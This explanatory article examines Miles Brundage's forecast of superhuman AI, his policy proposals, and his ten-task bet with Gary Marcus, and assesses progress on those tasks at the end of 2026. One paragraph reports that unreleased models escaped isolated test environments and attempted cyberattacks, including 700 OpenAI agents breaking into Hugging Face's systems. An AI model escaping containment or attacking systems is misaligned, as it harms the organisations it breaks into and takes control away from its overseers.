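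The update added open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These two tasks don't represent all work that requires judgment, and both results depend partly on the graders' taste. Still, designing good evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, the field where developers most want their models to do well.

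Success rates inside the companies are also modest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46 percent of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours. An employer would expect more from a human intern, but the figure doesn't contradict the announcement about the research intern, since a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take an afternoon.

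Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those at Google. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were above 110. He also found that the gap was widening.

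Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that benchmark task lengths describe office work, but it is weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving. Staff choose what to delegate, and they may hand over harder or vaguer tasks as agents get better, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often, though people there still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

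AI has improved at both mathematics and messier work, but so far its superhuman results are in fields where a computer can check the answer. For Brundage's forecast to hold, AI must also surpass people at messier work within the next few years.

### What he thought governments should do

In December 2024, Brundage had recently decided that security should come first. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Brundage argued that a country can't govern the technology if it can't control where the weights go. He wanted government and industry to build secure chips and datacentres together. In June 2025, he wrote that he knew of no company that even claimed it could reliably keep out the more sophisticated attackers.

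Brundage thought nobody would monopolise superhuman AI, but he still saw value in guarding model weights, even if a rival could build a similar model within months. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, he argued that different parts of AI spread at different speeds. Ideas leak easily, but chips are very hard to copy, and a thief who stole o1's weights still could not run it on OpenAI's scale. Security therefore delays the spread of dangerous abilities without preventing it. He wanted society to use the delay to prepare, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics.

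He set the end of 2025 as the deadline for comprehensive AI regulation in the United States. By then he also wanted many more AI engineers with security clearance in government, much better safety practices at companies, and significant progress in international talks on military AI. He thought there was no time for another round of papers and commissions about these immediate steps.

Congress missed the deadline. Almost a year later, on 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI, but none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Brundage had described what the country needed, not what he expected it to do, so the missed deadline doesn't count as a failed forecast.

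One of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked for a slower pace after unreleased models escaped from their isolated test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If governments responded to incidents like these, and to warnings like Brundage's, with strict limits, the exception he made for a crackdown could apply, and superhuman AI might arrive later than he expects.

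## Who disagrees with him, and what will his bet with Gary Marcus show?

When people at AI companies say AI will soon become far more capable, critics often call it hype, since the companies want customers and investors to believe it. Brundage partly agreed when he left OpenAI. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and that his own analysis had surely been somewhat biased, though he had tried hard to be impartial. He hoped leaving would make him less biased and more credible.

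He had less patience with the theory that warnings about AI are a sales pitch. In a remark that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 96 o3 but not yet for thee*, he imagined the heads of aspirin companies signing an open letter saying aspirin might cause an infection that kills everyone, and journalists concluding that they just wanted to sell more aspirin. The analogy is a fair answer to people who think companies invent dangers to sell products, but it doesn't help much with claims about fast AI progress, because investors would welcome a prediction that AI will soon outperform lawyers and doctors.

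He also replied, in the December 2024 post, that anyone could check the evidence. But in the same post he asked readers to "please, please trust me" that the chief executives' forecasts were not hype, which would be unnecessary if the public evidence were enough.

Brundage suggested, as a partial explanation, that outsiders may find it harder to take in what the evidence means because they don't live with it every day, as company staff do. That may be true, but staff would also feel more certain than outsiders if they had simply persuaded one another. Brundage knew of that danger, having partly blamed his social circle for his mistakes about 2017. In October he had admitted that he didn't know exactly why people in the industry grasped the pace of AI more easily.

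A public bet is a better answer to the charge of hype, because readers can check the result without trusting him.

### The terms of the bet

Gary Marcus is a scientist and author who has long criticised generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. On 30 December 2024, he and Brundage agreed on ten tasks for their bet. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

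| Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film | Know when to laugh, explain the characters and the plot twist, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| Understand a new mainstream novel | Reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries, with no obvious invented facts |
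| Learn almost any new video game | Master the basics within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in the game's world |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Invent no cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Work from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user; joining up existing libraries doesn't count |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement |
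| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little or no human involvement |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | "Paradigm-shifting", with little or no human involvement |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Succeed on all of 20 test papers from different areas |

Marcus had proposed most of these tests in essays from 2023 and 2024. He and Brundage left out the physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on hardware advances and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They also made the mathematical task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The test papers can now rely only on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on results that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading.

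A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone they like and may take months, so a verdict may not come until well into 2028. They will judge whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, using $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide, so a task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

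Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so Marcus would find it hard to dismiss a win for Brundage. They did not agree that seven or fewer would be strong evidence of the opposite.

### What the odds reveal

Let p be the probability that Brundage wins. Leaving aside which charity does more good, his average result is

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p)

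which is zero when p = 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. If he thought his chances were lower, he would expect to lose money. The bet therefore seems to supply the number that was missing from "almost certain", and it attaches that number to a date.

But both men also pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so $22,000 will go to charities the winner chooses. If Brundage would have given $20,000 to charity anyway, and a dollar for Marcus's charity is worth a fraction v of a dollar for his own, then winning gains him 2,000(1 − v) and losing costs him 20,000(1 − v). The break-even point is still 91 percent, but the stakes are smaller. If v is 0.8, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400, and his reputation is probably a larger stake than the money. He could accept poor odds at these stakes because he thought the publicity was worthwhile, and the two men wrote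 that they wanted to contribute to public debate, not make money.

We can learn even less about Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and he added a note asking readers not to infer them that way. He comes out ahead on average if Brundage's chance of winning is below 91 percent, so he would have been happy to accept whether he put that chance at 5 percent or 85 percent.

Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad bet. In early January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning. At that probability, and without the pledge, he would lose $16,260 on average. But the forecast is almost two years old and predates R1 and all later AI developments.

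### Why he needs a masterpiece or a discovery

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks require work that very few people ever produce: the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries. If AI fails at all three, he loses even if it does the other seven perfectly.

| Successes among books, screenplays and discoveries | Failures he can afford among the other seven |
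|---|---|
| 0 | He has already lost |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |

If AI succeeds at only one of the three, it must therefore manage all seven of the others for Brundage to win. If each of those seven had a 90 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of managing all of them would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The real chance would be higher because the same advances help with several of the tasks.

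Scott Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025) that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. In his view, Marcus talked in public as though modern AI were mostly hype, and then bet on whether it would do Nobel-quality science within three years. Alexander worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists, although most people would have considered this extremely fast progress. Brundage could still win in that case through the clean sweep. But Alexander was right that the threshold is very high, and that Brundage could lose even if AI advanced faster than nearly everyone expected.

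### How the tasks stand at the end of 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, started by gleem, quotes the remark, which comes from a post that Marcus described as very tentative. The remark is also a limited guide to how the bet stands, because the judges have to decide what is feasible, not what someone has already demonstrated, and Marcus was writing before the mathematical results of October.

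Those results have improved Brundage's chances on scientific discovery, which looked like one of the hardest tasks. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is probably the strongest candidate, since many other results relied on the hypothesis. The judges would first have to decide whether mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science. Neither field has a Nobel Prize, but the bet requires only a discovery of Nobel calibre.

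They would also have to decide how much human help "little or no human involvement" allows. Someone has to build the system and give it a problem, and in the case of a famous conjecture, people have already posed the question. A strict judge could insist that AI find the question too, because the task is to "come up with" discoveries. That would be a demanding reading, since human scientists win prizes for answering questions other people asked. The results are important enough, so a judge could reject them only because of the wording.

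The case for books and screenplays is much weaker. *Hurtling through 2026*, from the middle of that year, considered whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into at least ten hours of text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an admired game. The answer from two leading models, Sol and Fable, was that this had clearly not happened yet. This is weak evidence, because a game isn't a novel and AI models were judging AI. But the bet requires long works with few human edits, and developers can't train a model to write them by checking each chapter against an answer key.

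The judges could make these tasks easier by assessing the work blind. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post suggested mixing unfamiliar AI-written books with prizewinning ones and asking the judges to tell them apart. An AI book would pass if the judges took it for a prizewinner. With books and screenplays, AI would probably pass both or fail both under such a test, since each needs a long plot and convincing characters.

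There is good evidence of progress on video games. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar problems, calling the model a "meaningful step change" in its ability to solve new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. OpenAI chose the quotation for the launch, but the foundation is a separate organisation. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation of work to take much longer than Brundage's forecast implies, thinks AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The bet also requires AI to learn quickly, so a system that needed weeks of practice for each game would fail.

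The remaining six tasks depend heavily on reliability. Chatbots already summarise novels and draft legal briefs, but the bet rules out invented scenes, facts and cases. In mathematics, a system must convert 20 papers out of 20. If it could convert 95 percent of such papers and its failures were independent, it would have only a 36 percent chance of passing (0.95²⁰). The computer-checked refutation in October suggests that AI can handle this kind of work at research level, but converting other people's papers is a different job because they leave out steps their authors consider obvious.

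Bug-free code may be harder than it sounds. OpenAI's agents are still far from reliable on the research tasks that staff delegate to them, though these involve more than programming. On the other hand, the terms don't specify whether the 10,000 lines should be a routine website or a very difficult compiler. Another commenter pointed out that any system can produce one good legal brief by luck. The judges will have to decide how many attempts to examine, and that choice could easily determine whether AI passes a task.

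One of the two men hinted at how lenient the judges might be. When a reader asked about films that confuse people too, he replied that machines didn't have to be "magic" and that, if he were judging, he would accept an answer that gave considerations on each side.

Brundage could realistically win if the October discoveries count and AI can do all seven of the less ambitious tasks by the deadline, a little over a year away. But putting his chances near 91 percent would require a generous reading of the evidence.

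### Why Marcus doubts it

Marcus doesn't rule out AGI. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he described language models as useful groundwork for a later technology, but doubted they would ever bring about the revolution their developers had promised. He also complained that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers can't make them reliably do what people want.

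Marcus's main technical objection is to scaling, the idea that more data and computing power will be enough to reach AGI. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program works with explicit rules and representations, as a calculator or a database does. At a 2026 event covered in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argued that pure language models would not reach AGI without symbolic methods, and that the big companies had quietly started adding them while still praising scale in public.

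Marcus pointed to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as evidence that scaling had disappointed. In *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, he collected complaints from users, many of whom had expected the model to be AGI. Their disappointment showed that expectations had been too high, but it is poor evidence that progress had stalled. A year later, Marcus wrote that multiple reports suggested GPT-6 Astra was a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because the model built and used symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work.

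If Marcus is right about that, he could win the argument about method but still lose the bet, because its terms cover any AI system. A hybrid of neural and symbolic parts would count for Brundage. The two would then probably argue over whether the hybrid was the "major new paradigm" that Brundage had thought unnecessary.

Marcus's concern about reliability is more relevant to the bet's outcome. After Astra launched, he thought the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. METR's findings on messy work fit this expectation. Marcus was still confident in December 2026, when he told a summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay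 genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

Brundage and Marcus are closer on policy than their bet suggests. Brundage thinks there should be "brakes" on AI progress, and Marcus would also worry about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values didn't keep up.

### People with later dates

Other forecasters disagree with Brundage's timeline, though they haven't answered him directly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil and expects superintelligence next year, puts that chance above 50 percent. Erdil's milestone is stricter than Brundage's, because AI could also surpass the experts without an explosion, but his 20 percent is still hard to reconcile with Brundage's "almost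 certain".

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave a later range in 2025. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in Hyperdimensional, he guessed that developers would first build a qualitatively different kind of system between 2029 and 2035, one that would pursue goals over long periods and keep learning from experience, as a person does in a new job. He stressed his uncertainty and would not have been very surprised if it came much sooner. The early end of his range overlaps with Brundage's window. Both could also be right because Ball was describing how a system learns and acts, while Brundage was describing how well it performs.

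They differ more clearly about what governments should do in the meantime. Brundage wanted comprehensive regulation before superhuman AI arrived. Ball thought governments generally should not base policy on the speculative effects of breakthroughs that hadn't happened, because early rules are hard to undo. His example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that determined which models it covered by the computing power used to train them. He considered that threshold out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

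Ball did change his mind in response to new evidence. He had opposed SB 1047 partly because models were still poor at reflecting and catching their own mistakes. After OpenAI released o1, he took the risk of catastrophe more seriously, and he later supported a successor bill, SB 53. One of his readers objected that waiting was also risky, because if AI politics became as coarse and populist as Ball predicted, good laws might be harder to pass by the time he was sure they were needed.
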